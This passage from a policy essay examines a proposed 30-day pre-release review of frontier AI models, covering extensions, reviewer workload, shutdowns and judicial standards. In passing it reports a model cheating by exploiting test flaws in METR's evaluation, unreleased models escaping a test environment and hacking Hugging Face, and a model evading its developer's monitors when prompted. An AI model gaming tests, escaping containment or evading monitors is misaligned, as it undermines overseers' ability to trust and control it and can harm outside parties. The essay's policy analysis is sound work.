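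That incentive did not keep developers in Britain's testing program. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before launch. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) described reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies are American and might treat their own government differently. Still, AISI had earlier helped Anthropic improve its safeguards, and it cannot help fix a model before launch if it gets access only afterward.

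Thirty days is enough for a decent test, but by Landolt and colleagues' estimates, defenders would need months to fix the problems it reveals. A wait of months would be much harder to justify for the majority of models, which turn out to add no new danger. The rule therefore applies the longer wait only to models with a specific problem.

### One extension, and then a judge

OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation for the most capable models, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed the statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

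Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that such a rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. The objection is strong, especially for open weights. But if a heavy workload were reason enough, an understaffed agency could extend every filing, and the longer wait would become normal. The illustrative rule therefore allows an extension only for a concern about the particular model. The agency would have to name the test that caused the concern and ask only for material that could resolve it.

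The agency should also have to share preliminary results by day 21, so that a developer doesn't first learn of a problem on day 29. METR did something similar with GPT-5. It received a first version of the model on July 10, 2025, and reported preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release.

Anthropic's proposal, as Khan describes it, goes further than OpenAI's because it would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. The illustrative rule gives that power to a judge instead, as merger law does. The rule should stop other agencies from blocking the same model over the same risk without going to that judge. Otherwise, a developer could wait 30 days and then receive an export-control letter like the one Anthropic got in June.

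The agency would grant early termination to models that add nothing dangerous to what people can already use. It should announce the decision only after the model is released, because announcing it sooner could reveal an unannounced product.

The quarterly figures would cover filings, extensions, early endings, lawsuits and the median wait. They should also include the number of waits that ended before the agency had finished any test, which would show how often it let a wait end without examining the model. Britain publishes much less. In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in Parliament which companies' models AISI had received before release, and he replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing.

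### How many models would be waiting?

Suppose the agency extends 5% of filings, always on day 30, and developers take 60 days to answer. An extended filing then takes 30 + 60 + 30 = 120 days. The average wait is

0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 120 = 34.5 days

The average number of filings open at once is the number filed per year multiplied by the average wait in years. With 40 filings a year and an average wait of 34.5 days, about 3.8 are open at once (40 × 34.5 ÷ 365). The next table changes only the share of filings whose wait the agency extends, using some rates from mergers and drug trials for comparison.

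| Share extended | Where a similar rate occurs | Average wait | Filings open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Second requests in merger review | 31.8 days | 3.5 |
| 5% | Assumed above | 34.5 days | 3.8 |
| 9% | Clinical holds on new drugs, fiscal 2013 | 38.1 days | 4.2 |
| 22% | Clinical holds on cell and gene therapies | 49.8 days | 5.5 |
| 50% | No close comparison | 75 days | 8.2 |

Early termination can matter more than the extension rate. If the agency extended 5% of filings but ended half of all waits on day 10, the average wait would drop to 24.5 days, and an average of 2.7 filings would be open at once.

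The agency's workload would sometimes rise above the average. If filings arrived at random and 5% were extended, the agency would have seven or more open at once about 9% of the time. Real filings would probably bunch together more than random ones, because developers respond to each other's launches.

Forty filings a year is a guess. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that six models once came out within three months, a rate of 24 a year. The count could rise quickly if every variant needed its own filing. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two related models and an agent product added to that safety document within four weeks of GPT-6 Astra's launch on September 3, 2026. With 120 filings a year, the agency would have about 11 open at once.

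Money is probably not the main obstacle at the lower figure. Khan reads an earlier House draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would be $2.5 million for each of 40 filings if CAISI did nothing else. Khan expects more trouble from hiring experts at government salaries and setting up classified computer systems.

### Five filings

In each case, the developer first files on Monday, March 1, 2027.

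| Case | What changes the clock | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|
| Routine model | The agency ends the wait on March 17 | March 17 |
| Alarming result on day 25 | The agency extends on March 26, and the developer answers on May 25 | June 25, unless a judge blocks it |
| Shutdown | Nothing, under the rule as written | April 1 |
| Piecemeal filing | The last required item arrives on March 22 | April 22 |
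| Model changed after filing | The developer files a stronger version on March 17 | April 1 for the old version, April 17 for the new one |

The routine model is a little better at coding than its predecessor and no better at hacking or biology than models already on sale. The staff need about two weeks to check this. If they never reviewed the filing, the developer could still release the model on April 1. Cloud companies might want proof that the release was lawful, so the agency's computer could issue a receipt on the day of filing that shows when the wait ends. Nobody would then need a letter of approval.

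An alarming result on day 25 may be an error in the test. When METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it estimated the length of software task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it discarded them. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

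With five days left, the agency could not responsibly ignore a result like that or go to court over it. It would extend the wait, say which reading worried it, and ask for records of the suspicious attempts and access to repeat the test. The developer could shorten the delay by answering in 10 days, which would make May 6 the earliest release date.

Release by default looks worst during a government shutdown. If a shutdown sent the reviewers home on March 8 for 43 days, the length of the 2025 shutdown, the wait would still end on March 31, with the test barely begun. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could then release the model, because the blueprint lists a lack of personnel among the causes of delay that should not hold up a developer. Pausing the clock until the government reopened would extend the 30-day wait to 73 days, and a longer shutdown would extend it further, without limit.

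Keeping the reviewers at work is better. Federal law already lets agencies do this in emergencies that threaten life or property, and Congress could say that these reviews qualify. As a fallback, the rule could allow a single 15-day pause, which would move the earliest release to April 16. A longer pause might be reasonable for open-weight releases.

A developer might hand over its model on March 1 but hold back its internal test results for three weeks. If the 30-day wait began with the first delivery, the agency would have only nine days to read the results. Under the rule, the agency lists them as missing by March 8, and the wait begins when they arrive. Staff could still start testing the model on March 1. The developer would gain nothing by stalling, and a disorganized one would lose only the time it took to finish the filing.

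Developers often improve a model up to its launch, so a review may cover an earlier version than the one people eventually use. Restarting the wait after every change would discourage late safety fixes. The rule should let a developer strengthen safeguards or correct an error at any time, as long as it tells the agency. An increase in dangerous capability would require a new filing. Removing safeguards would also require one, even if the underlying model stayed the same, as it does between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Making a hosted model downloadable would require a new filing for the same reason.

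### What would a judge decide?

Some dangers arise before a company files notice of a release. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing independent evaluators inside AI companies continuously to watch for such problems. A waiting period cannot replace this monitoring, because the models are already running before it begins.

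The rule's more serious weakness is the court clause. Judges in merger cases can consult decades of decisions on what harms competition, but they have no comparable legal standard for AI models. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. If the definition were left to an agency, it could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

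Congress could write a rough standard itself. For example, a judge could block a release if the agency showed that, after allowing for safeguards, the new model would probably make many people much more able to cause mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage than the models already available to them would.

GPT-6 Astra shows how hard that would be to apply. OpenAI says the model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it anyway, with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was much harder to trick into harmful answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. An agency could cite the Critical rating and the evasion, and the developer could cite the stronger safeguards and the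 resistance to trickery. The judge would then have to decide how much protection was enough, without an accepted way to measure it.

Better testing would only partly help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave, and that tests before release cannot anticipate every failure. When the evidence is this uncertain, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The illustrative rule puts that burden on the agency, so judges would probably block very few hosted models. Making the developer prove its model safe would reverse the outcome in most close cases, but the rule would then work much like a license.

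The standard would be easier to apply to open weights. A judge could largely disregard safeguards that users can remove and focus on what the model can do and whether people can already download something equally dangerous. Both questions are still difficult, but testers can at least test the new model alongside the best downloadable ones and show the judge the results.
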